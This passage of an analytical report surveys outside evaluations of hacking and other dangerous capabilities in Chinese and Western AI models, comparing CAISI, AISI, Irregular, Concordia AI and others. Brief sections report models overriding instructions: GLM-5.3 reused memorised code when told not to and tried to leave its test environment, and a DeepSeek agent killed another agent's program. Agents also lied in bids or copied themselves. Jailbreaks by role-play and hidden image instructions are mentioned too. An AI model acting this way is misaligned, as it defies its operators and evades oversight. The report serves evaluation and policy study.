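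AISI reached the same conclusion with different tests. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's 70 short cyber tasks. This was true at each of the four difficulty levels, although only eight of the tasks were at the expert level.

The Chinese models compared less well on AISI's cyber ranges than on its short tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the simulated company network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range, and Sonnet 4.5 was not a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

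AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Outsiders cannot check the older figure because it comes from internal tests of models that AISI does not name. The newer figure may understate how far Chinese developers are behind, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

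AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not specifically tune its set-up for them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. None of the 2026 evaluations in the table measures how much a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but did not refuse when CAISI asked it to develop attacks as an agent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones.

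GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's models had been in 2025. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. That search covered only one type of attack with one malicious goal. Z.ai's progress is also little evidence of progress at DeepSeek. CAISI's safeguard tests covered only misuse by prompting.

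### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release on 16 July 2026. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2, but neither could yet download Kimi K3, and its hosting setup limited them to selected cyber tests.

The table combines figures from CAISI with more exact benchmark scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

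| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the cyber range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, a model earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a browser flaw to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3's 32.2% score came entirely from the earlier stages, while the American models reached the last stage on almost half of the tasks.

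In the cyber range, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If the average of 17 steps covers all ten attempts, the other nine averaged about 15. Four closed models had completed the range in earlier tests, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so the agencies could easily have seen no successes. The range is also easier to attack than many real networks, because it has no active defenders, has a route deliberately built in for the attacker and does not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

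Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, and CAISI's earlier results show that one benchmark can mislead. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on ExploitBench (38.1% and 40.7%), but GPT-5.5 led by 22 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Kimi K3 could therefore be considerably better or worse at hacking than its overall score suggests, although it also finished well behind the leading American models in the cyber range.

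The report does not identify those leaders, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so the 76.2% is hard to interpret. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report from two weeks earlier, the highest ExploitBench score was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview. The agencies may have used newer models for the Kimi K3 comparison or changed how they ran the test. GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, and neither report explains why.

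The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because of how Moonshot trained it. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would have seen few examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on an accusation from an official of a rival government, and the joint test was not designed to examine it.

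### The missing follow-up, and GLM-5.3

AISI said in July that it would give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed, but AISI does not appear to have published the results. When CAISI updated the joint assessment on 12 August, it still called the results preliminary and based the overall score on the one benchmark.

The governments have published more about Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In mid-August, Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model yet at cyber tasks and about four months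 behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic's tests give a rough check on that estimate. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so the similar results are consistent with a gap of about four months. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it published the figures in a post criticising Z.ai's decision to release the model without stronger safeguards.

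The security company Irregular found a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest American model. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. Astra was well ahead, but the two sets of attacks were not identical, so the gap can't be measured precisely from these scores.

Irregular also noticed that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. A test that checks only the final answer would have marked those attempts as correct. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, claims more broadly that Chinese models can behave differently from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee aims to reduce American dependence on Chinese AI, but Irregular's result is a concrete example of behavior that a benchmark score can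 miss.

The GLM-5.3 assessment came out three months after the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. This assessment and the two July reports suggest that the instruction did not apply to Chinese models for a while, or that CAISI had exceptions. CAISI's reports still covered new Chinese models, but they covered American ones mainly for comparison.

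Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a newer Moonshot model came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber material. If that result holds up, it weakens The Decoder's explanation that a shortage of hacking examples caused Kimi K3's poor scores. Neither government appears to have published a test of the newer model.

### How the two governments choose Chinese models

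CAISI has instructions to evaluate frontier models from China, their adoption abroad, and any security weaknesses or foreign influence they might carry. It has not published a detailed rule for choosing between models, but it has picked the ones that looked strongest. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release, DeepSeek V4 the best Chinese model it had tested, and GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model from any country.

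AISI's rule is narrower, since it covers only open-weight models likely to lead the others in hacking. A Chinese model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The two governments have different aims but have tested largely the same models. All the Chinese models with named capability scores in these evaluations come from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Alibaba appears once, when CAISI included a Qwen model in its censorship comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking.

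Both testers evaluated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, so readers can compare their results. But testing the same models leaves less capacity to test other developers' models, and it makes a claim such as "the most capable open-weight model" depend on the testers' guess about which models were worth testing.

CAISI now publishes its reports much sooner after a model's release. DeepSeek-R1 was about eight months old when CAISI's first report came out. The delay was five weeks for Kimi K2 Thinking, three for GLM-5.2 and one for Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 report included the fewest tests of these reports.

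### American models with their filters off

The closed American models had their filters off in the Kimi K3 tests, as they did in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 as downloaded, with no added filters.

This allows a fairly equal comparison of what the models can do. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI usually got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in its tests, so refusals probably do not explain its low scores.

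The comparison is less useful for judging what a criminal could do. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and use all of the hacking ability that CAISI measured. But someone with an ordinary account cannot get the performance that CAISI got from GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's filters would block some of the work. So a Chinese open-weight model may be more helpful to an attacker than an American model with twice its score.

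Attackers can also remove an open-weight model's refusals or train it on examples of hacking. Neither CAISI nor AISI tested models altered in these ways, so the published scores are closer to a minimum for what skilled attackers could do with Chinese open-weight models.

### Is CAISI neutral?

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI companies to win. When it published the first DeepSeek report, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the report's description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". A company that spoke this way about a competitor would struggle to convince anyone that its tests were fair.

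CAISI also relies partly on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. PortBench is secret, so neither DeepSeek nor an independent laboratory can check it for mistakes.

In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI responds that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. That rules out the simplest kind of bias, in which a tester runs many benchmarks and reports only those that make a rival look bad. But a tester can still commit in advance to benchmarks on which it expects its own country's models to do well. CAISI does not cite a public record that would let readers check when it made the commitment, and it does not repeat the claim in its GLM-5.2 report two months later.

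Between those two reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and the whole category of abstract reasoning from the set, and added ExploitBench. DeepSeek V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, so dropping it suggests that CAISI wasn't trying to make Chinese models look bad.

Several of CAISI's other choices and findings also favoured the Chinese companies. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5% to 10% lower without it. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 was unusually hard to hijack for an open-weight model.

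The case against DeepSeek V4 would also hold without PortBench. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by an estimated 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI developed CTF-Archive-Diamond, but the benchmark is public, so other laboratories can run it to check the result.

US officials also have competing interests in how capable Chinese models appear. Lutnick's message is most persuasive if the models are weak, while officials who want tighter controls on them have reason to stress their capabilities. CAISI described GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model but significantly behind the American frontier, which doesn't obviously serve either interest.

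The best outside check of CAISI's results is AISI's work on GLM-5.2. The British agency has close ties to CAISI and is not neutral between the United States and China, but it used its own tasks and still found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is not a second check, because the two agencies produced it together. AISI has also published nothing comparable on programming, science or mathematics, so its results do not directly support CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind overall.

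## Who tests the Chinese models that those two governments leave out?

Security companies, universities and several Chinese organisations have tested models that CAISI and AISI have not, including closed models from ByteDance and Alibaba. Only some of these tests measure dangerous capabilities, and they largely leave out Baidu, Xiaomi and the smaller Chinese developer StepFun.

### Irregular, METR and two security vendors

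Irregular ran its own copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it did not need help from Z.ai or Moonshot. Of the three sets of tests it used, Atomic Tasks are short technical problems, CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks, and FrontierCyber involves researching flaws in real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes three Atomic Tasks that GLM-5.2 solved, but the model solved nothing in the other two sets. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen complete a CyScenarioBench challenge, though it also solved nothing in FrontierCyber.

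These results partly make up for the follow-up on Kimi K3 that AISI promised and does not appear to have published. But Irregular does not give the number of tasks or attempts, so Kimi K3's success could be one lucky run among many. Closed models began solving CyScenarioBench challenges in early 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Kimi K3 trails closed models on this test by roughly four to six months. That is close to the lag AISI estimated for earlier open-weight models.

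Irregular also agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2's main weakness is completing long attacks. It judged the model's overall hacking ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found all three better at completing long attacks. Irregular's clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the companies whose models it tested, so its agreement with a government tester makes its result more credible.

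Two other security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Semgrep tested whether models could find a common flaw that lets one user open another user's data. It scored them by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of reported flaws that are real and R is the share of real flaws the model finds. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 37% and 28% for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. In Graphistry's test of security investigations, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges.

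These scores don't contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models at hacking. Finding a flaw and investigating an incident are useful skills for defenders, and neither requires a model to carry out a whole attack.

METR tested Chinese models much earlier. Its *Evaluation reports* lists reports from 2025 on DeepSeek-V3 (12 February), DeepSeek-R1 (5 March) and several DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models (27 June). METR did this work without the companies' involvement, but by late 2026 the results were too old to show what DeepSeek's or Alibaba's current models could do.

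### Shanghai AI Laboratory's scores for closed models

The best public evidence about closed Chinese models comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also develops its own models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from ten other developers, finishing on 31 January 2026.

For hacking, they used PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments. Each model had five attempts at each task, and one success was enough. The overall score is

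score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

where A covers 17 tasks with one vulnerable machine and B covers seven tasks with several machines, most of which also include safe ones. C covers five attacks that have to pass through one machine to reach the next, and D covers three machines protected by firewalls. The published scores for ten models, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Developer | Access | One vulnerable machine | Overall |
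|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 0.59 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Closed | 0.41 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | Closed | 0.35 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | ByteDance | Closed | 0.35 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | Open | 0.41 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed | 0.47 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | Open | 0.35 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | Open | 0.29 | 0.075 |
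| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | Moonshot | Open | 0.24 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 0.06 | 0.012 |

Alibaba's and ByteDance's closed models did slightly better than every Chinese open-weight model in the test, so a tester that looks only at open weights could miss the Chinese model that is best at hacking. But the lead is very small. Qwen3-max scored only 0.037 higher than MiniMax-M2.1, which is less than the 0.06 a model would gain by solving one more of the five chained attacks.

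The report also contains errors. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their results table shows one success each for three models, including MiniMax-M2.1. Removing those successes would lower each of the three models' scores by about 0.067 without changing the ranking. They also name Seed-OSS-36B as the weakest model, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored lower.

Grok 4's result is especially hard to believe. The model solved only one of the 17 simplest tasks, fewer than a small open-weight model from ByteDance, even though METR had found Grok 4 competitive with the best models of mid-2025. Refusals or a poor fit with the test software could explain the low score, and the same problems might have affected other models.

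PACEbench draws partly on public collections of software flaws, so sending the tasks to Alibaba's or ByteDance's servers would reveal little. This makes closed models easier to test, but some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

### Concordia AI and China's official testers

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs the broadest Chinese test series. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 with results for 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Over the previous year, the highest risk score for any model rose 31% in hacking and 38% in biology.

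Concordia AI's platform gives some information about companies that Western testers usually miss. Tencent's Hunyuan models showed a steep rise in biological risk, while MiniMax's risk scores rose and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. Its risk index takes safeguards into account as well as ability, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have low risk scores despite being very capable. A low score is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because its refusals are easy to remove.

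Concordia AI's absolute scores may also be too low. The highest score any model got in its tests on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 40%, whereas CAISI measured 73.5% for GPT-5, which Concordia AI also tested. The two organizations may have used different tasks or settings. Concordia AI's series is probably more useful for following trends than for judging the limits of a model's abilities.

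Concordia AI has continued the series. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are independent of the companies whose models they test, but they developed the risk framework behind the laboratory's tests together, so they are not completely independent of each other.

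China's official counterpart to AISI and CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 but did not seem to be set up to test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tests them. In July 2025 it rated the safety and security of nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. It put two of the 15 at high risk, nine at medium risk, three at low risk and one in its safest category, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

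CAICT usually withholds the names of the models behind its results. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* describes an earlier round that covered 16 models without publicly attributing scores to companies. CAICT may therefore know a lot about Chinese models while adding little to the public record on any one company. Companies also register to take part, so one that expects a bad result can stay out.

Chinese regulators appear to have their own estimate of how far the country's models lag. In July 2026, officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading American rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. The account comes from one unnamed diplomat and does not explain how the officials reached the figure.

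### Tests of how Chinese agents behave

Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API between 4 and 25 October 2026. DeepSeek released that version on 17 October, so without early access Fangcun had at most nine days with it. Fangcun presumably spent the earlier days on the older V4 models it used for comparison. Geo News (2026) reported the results on 27 October.

Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash was safer than those older versions in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. But in one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun had good reason to choose this model, which it said was the most used on OpenRouter in the week after release, according to The Straits Times.

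University researchers have done much of the other work on how these models behave. Reuters identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and other institutions had agents bid for contracts. The agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% with Kimi K2. After the agents learned from earlier rounds, the rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The Straits Times reported that American models produced similar results.

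Many of these experiments were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. They are also a poor measure of skill, because an agent that lies in a bid may still be unable to break into a network.

Some companies test their competitors' models too. A group at Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment in search of answers, according to Colville. Alibaba is independent of Z.ai, but it benefits if Z.ai's model looks worse than its own. The test did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

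### Who is left

The table covers the seven developers that these tests reach least, or whose leading models have been closed. A dash means that none of the results above names the company's models, though Concordia AI's 15 developers could include some of those companies.

| Developer | Outside results for named models or model families |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Older Qwen models (METR), Qwen3-max (PACEbench) |
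| ByteDance | Doubao-seed-1-8, Seed-OSS-36B (PACEbench) |
| Tencent | Hunyuan family (Concordia AI) |
| Baidu | – |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.1 (PACEbench), MiniMax family (Concordia AI) |
| Xiaomi | – |
| StepFun | – |

Closed models sold mainly in China are the hardest for foreign testers to examine. The tester has to run its tasks on the company's servers, which is a problem if the tasks are secret. It may also have trouble opening an account if the company requires Chinese identification. Filters can affect the results too. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains that models registered with the CAC are probably trained to give acceptable answers and subject to keyword filtering.

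Testing in English may also miss some behaviour. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated official talking points much more often in Chinese. Language probably matters less for hacking, where most of the work is code, than for persuasion or questions about biology. Translating a test also makes its scores harder to compare with scores from the English version.

Whether a tester covers Alibaba may depend on which version it wants to test. Qwen-3.7 was closed, but in July 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026). Even when a developer plans to release the weights, a tester that insists on running its own copy has to wait for them.

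Testers give MiniMax's open-weight models little attention, more likely because they expect DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai to have the leading open-weight model than because access is difficult. MiniMax-M2.1 has 230 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as Kimi K3, so it is much cheaper to host. The same expectation probably explains the lack of attention to Xiaomi and StepFun.

The software company Holistic AI tested an earlier MiniMax model, M2, and found that it resisted every jailbreak tried. Kimi K2 resisted only 42%, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. The M2 result is good evidence that the model's refusals were strong against those attacks, but it does not show what the model could do if someone removed those refusals.

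### What Chinese developers publish themselves

Developers' own reports rarely make up for the missing outside tests. The research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result specific to them, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

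That leaves 13 releases with some safety information but no result that met SemiAnalysis's standard. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

The 3.6% figure measures what companies disclose, not the share of models that anyone has tested. SemiAnalysis looked for results in model cards, release notes and technical reports, and warned that finding none did not prove a company had done no testing, according to Arab48. A company can therefore have no qualifying result for a model that Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested.

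SemiAnalysis's counting method also lowers the percentage. It included 116 research models and did not apply a flagship model's result to that model's other sizes and versions. If a company released ten versions of a model and published tests of only the main one, its rate would be 10%, even if the other nine were smaller and less capable. Companies divide their models into versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank companies on safety.

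SemiAnalysis also concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding depends less on how it counted versions. Baidu and StepFun are also missing from the named outside results, so the public has very little evidence about how people could misuse their best models.

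## Why are Mistral, Cohere, Amazon and similar Western developers rarely tested?

These developers probably get little attention because their models do not lead any group that a major tester follows. METR mostly follows the global frontier, and CAISI compares the best American models with the best Chinese ones. AISI's named results cover open-weight models that might be the best at hacking. None of the testers has given this explanation, and it fits Meta and xAI poorly because their models are closer to the frontier.

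The table lists outside work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards for eight Western developers. Nemesys Insights studied weapons risks for Amazon, Enkrypt AI is a security company, and Artificial Analysis has a Cyber Index as well as its general index. A dash means none of METR, CAISI or AISI has published a result for a named model. Smaller testers may have run some of these companies' models.

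| Developer | Outside work | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nemesys studies of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite; METR reviews of Amazon's test records | Amazon |
| Mistral | Enkrypt AI's safeguard tests of two Pixtral models; Artificial Analysis' cyber scores for Mistral Large 4 | The testers |
| Microsoft | – | |
| Cohere | – | |
| Nvidia | – | |
| IBM | – | |
| Meta | – | |
| xAI | METR's time horizon and a PACEbench score for Grok 4; Artificial Analysis' cyber scores for Grok 4.7 | The testers |

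### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon has brought in outsiders twice, but it published the findings itself and supplied most of the evidence that METR saw. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology study in which Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts and three experts scored the answers blind. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts it should definitely not answer.

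The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability it would need to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons, but that this ability alone was not enough.

The next study was much larger. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that Nemesys recruited nearly 800 participants and judged the model to be below the overall weapons threshold. But the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The paper does not give the size of the improvement, so outsiders cannot tell how serious it was or compare it with another company's result.

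METR read records of tests Amazon had run. It re-scored Nova Premier's work on six machine-learning research tasks after correcting for problems caused by the scaffold. Every solution either failed to work or did materially worse than the reference solution. METR also noticed that Amazon's filters were on during some simulated scenarios, and recommended repeating some of them with the filters off.

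METR agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross Amazon's threshold for automating AI research, basing this mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon. Amazon claims in its report that external reviewers agree the model is "safe for public release", but METR's quoted statement covers only one of Amazon's three thresholds.

Neither report describes an outside test of hacking. Amazon's own security teams tried to get Nova Premier to produce malware and find new software flaws. They allowed it a single response to each of 40 public hacking challenges, whereas METR makes six attempts at each task. A filter also stopped the model just before it finished one of the attacks. Its low hacking scores may therefore understate what it could do.

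Amazon plans to publish reports on other Nova models as they become generally available. If it gives selected customers a stronger model in a limited preview, that model may have no report.

### Microsoft, Cohere, Nvidia and IBM

Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and AISI should lead to some testing. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the work would include testing Microsoft's frontier models and assessing their safeguards, according to Fox Business. The two governments may therefore know a lot about these models, but they have not published results for any named Microsoft model.

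Cohere, Nvidia and IBM have no entry in METR's log or in CAISI's named results. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with public policies for managing severe risks from their models, including Cohere, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, but not Mistral or IBM. Yet Mistral has more published outside results than Cohere or Nvidia, so having a policy is a poor guide to whether outsiders have tested a company's models.

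### Mistral, and whether the EU has tested it

Most outside work on Mistral concerns its safeguards. In May 2025, Enkrypt AI found that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information, apparently compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025), the attacks used instructions hidden in images. Such ratios can mislead without the underlying rates, because if a rival gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a model that does so 40 times as often has a rate of only 4%.

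A forum post, *Hannibal Mistral*, found similar weaknesses in newer models, including Mistral Medium 3.5 from May 2026. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the user simply asked them to play a character.

Mistral offered a preview of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral claims the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

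Outsiders may have tested Large 4 privately. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports Mistral as saying that security experts and unnamed government authorities would get a less restricted version before the weights came out. No results appear to be public.

The EU has not published a test of a Mistral model's dangerous capabilities. The closest equivalent is work by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mistral says ENISA is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities, but this does not establish that Large 4 was one of them.

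One national body in the EU, the Institute of the Estonian Language, has published a result, but it concerns propaganda. The institute tested how well models recognised or rejected manipulative Russian content, and the best of Mistral's four models came 47th out of 60, according to Miller (2026), in *Mistral's Struggles Highlight Challenges in Generative AI and Investor Confidence*.

### Meta and xAI

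Meta's Muse Spark has no time horizon from METR and no named score in CAISI's assessments. Meta did take part in METR's pilot risk assessments. But it was missing from CAISI's May 2026 agreements, and in late June the White House was still urging it to submit its models for review, according to Hale (2026) in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*.

xAI did sign in May, but its public record is hardly better. METR measured Grok 4 in July 2025 and has published nothing on a later Grok. The best recent evidence is Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The last column shows the overall index, and the others show the three tests that make it up.

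| Model | CyberGym-E2E-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | CWE-Bench-AA | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 74% | 27% | 68% | 56 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 79% | 26% | 63% | 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 24% | 57% | 53 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 82% | 16% | 51% | 50 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74% | 20% | 56% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 37% | 63% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 27% | 58% | 29 |

Grok 4.7 shares the top score here, but Astra and Opus 5.5 declined some tasks. The index appears to be a plain average of the three tests. If Astra had matched GPT-6 Luna's 78% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, its index would have been 59, the highest in the table:

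(63 + 37 + 78) ÷ 3 ≈ 59

The table is therefore better evidence of how much help each model gives through its ordinary service than of how well it can hack. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* describes the index as a measure of how well models fix security flaws, so the index is also weak evidence of whether Grok could attack a whole network. AISI's cyber ranges would test that better, but AISI has not published a result for Grok.

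### Four explanations

One reason METR gave for leaving models out when it moved to its current test suite is that a weak model is unlikely to change its trend line. This reason fits Amazon well. METR had already seen Nova Premier fail or do badly on all six research tasks it reviewed, so it had little to learn from spending a week or two on a full evaluation.

But METR has made exceptions, such as publishing time horizons for two old Qwen models in June 2025, when neither could have affected the frontier. Weakness is also a poor explanation for why xAI's models are rarely tested, because Grok 4 was competitive with the best models of mid-2025 and Grok 4.7 does well on the Cyber Index.

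Governments may also lack a security motive to test companies from their own or allied countries. CAISI has instructions to evaluate Chinese models but no known instructions to evaluate French or Canadian ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro at length, even though the model was roughly as capable as OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. It probably would not have tested an equally capable Canadian model at such length.

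Political priorities could influence CAISI's choices even more in future, since its officials have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). None of this explains METR's choices, because METR is a nonprofit.

The lack of a testing agreement may partly explain Meta's missing results, but Microsoft and xAI signed agreements and have no named CAISI scores either. Testers don't need an agreement to test open-weight models from Mistral, Nvidia or IBM.

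Low use could explain why testers overlook Cohere and IBM, which sell mainly to businesses. It is a poor explanation for Meta, whose assistant is built into WhatsApp and Instagram. METR, CAISI and AISI have not said that they require a minimum number of users before testing a model.

The first two explanations seem the strongest for Mistral, Amazon, Cohere and IBM. A Chinese model that is behind the leading models can still interest CAISI because it may be the best in China. But CAISI draws no trend line for Europe, where Mistral's best model might rank first.

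None of the four explanations fits xAI well. METR's limited capacity and the US government's reluctance to publish results on American models are more plausible explanations.

### Mistral Large 4 and its Chinese rivals

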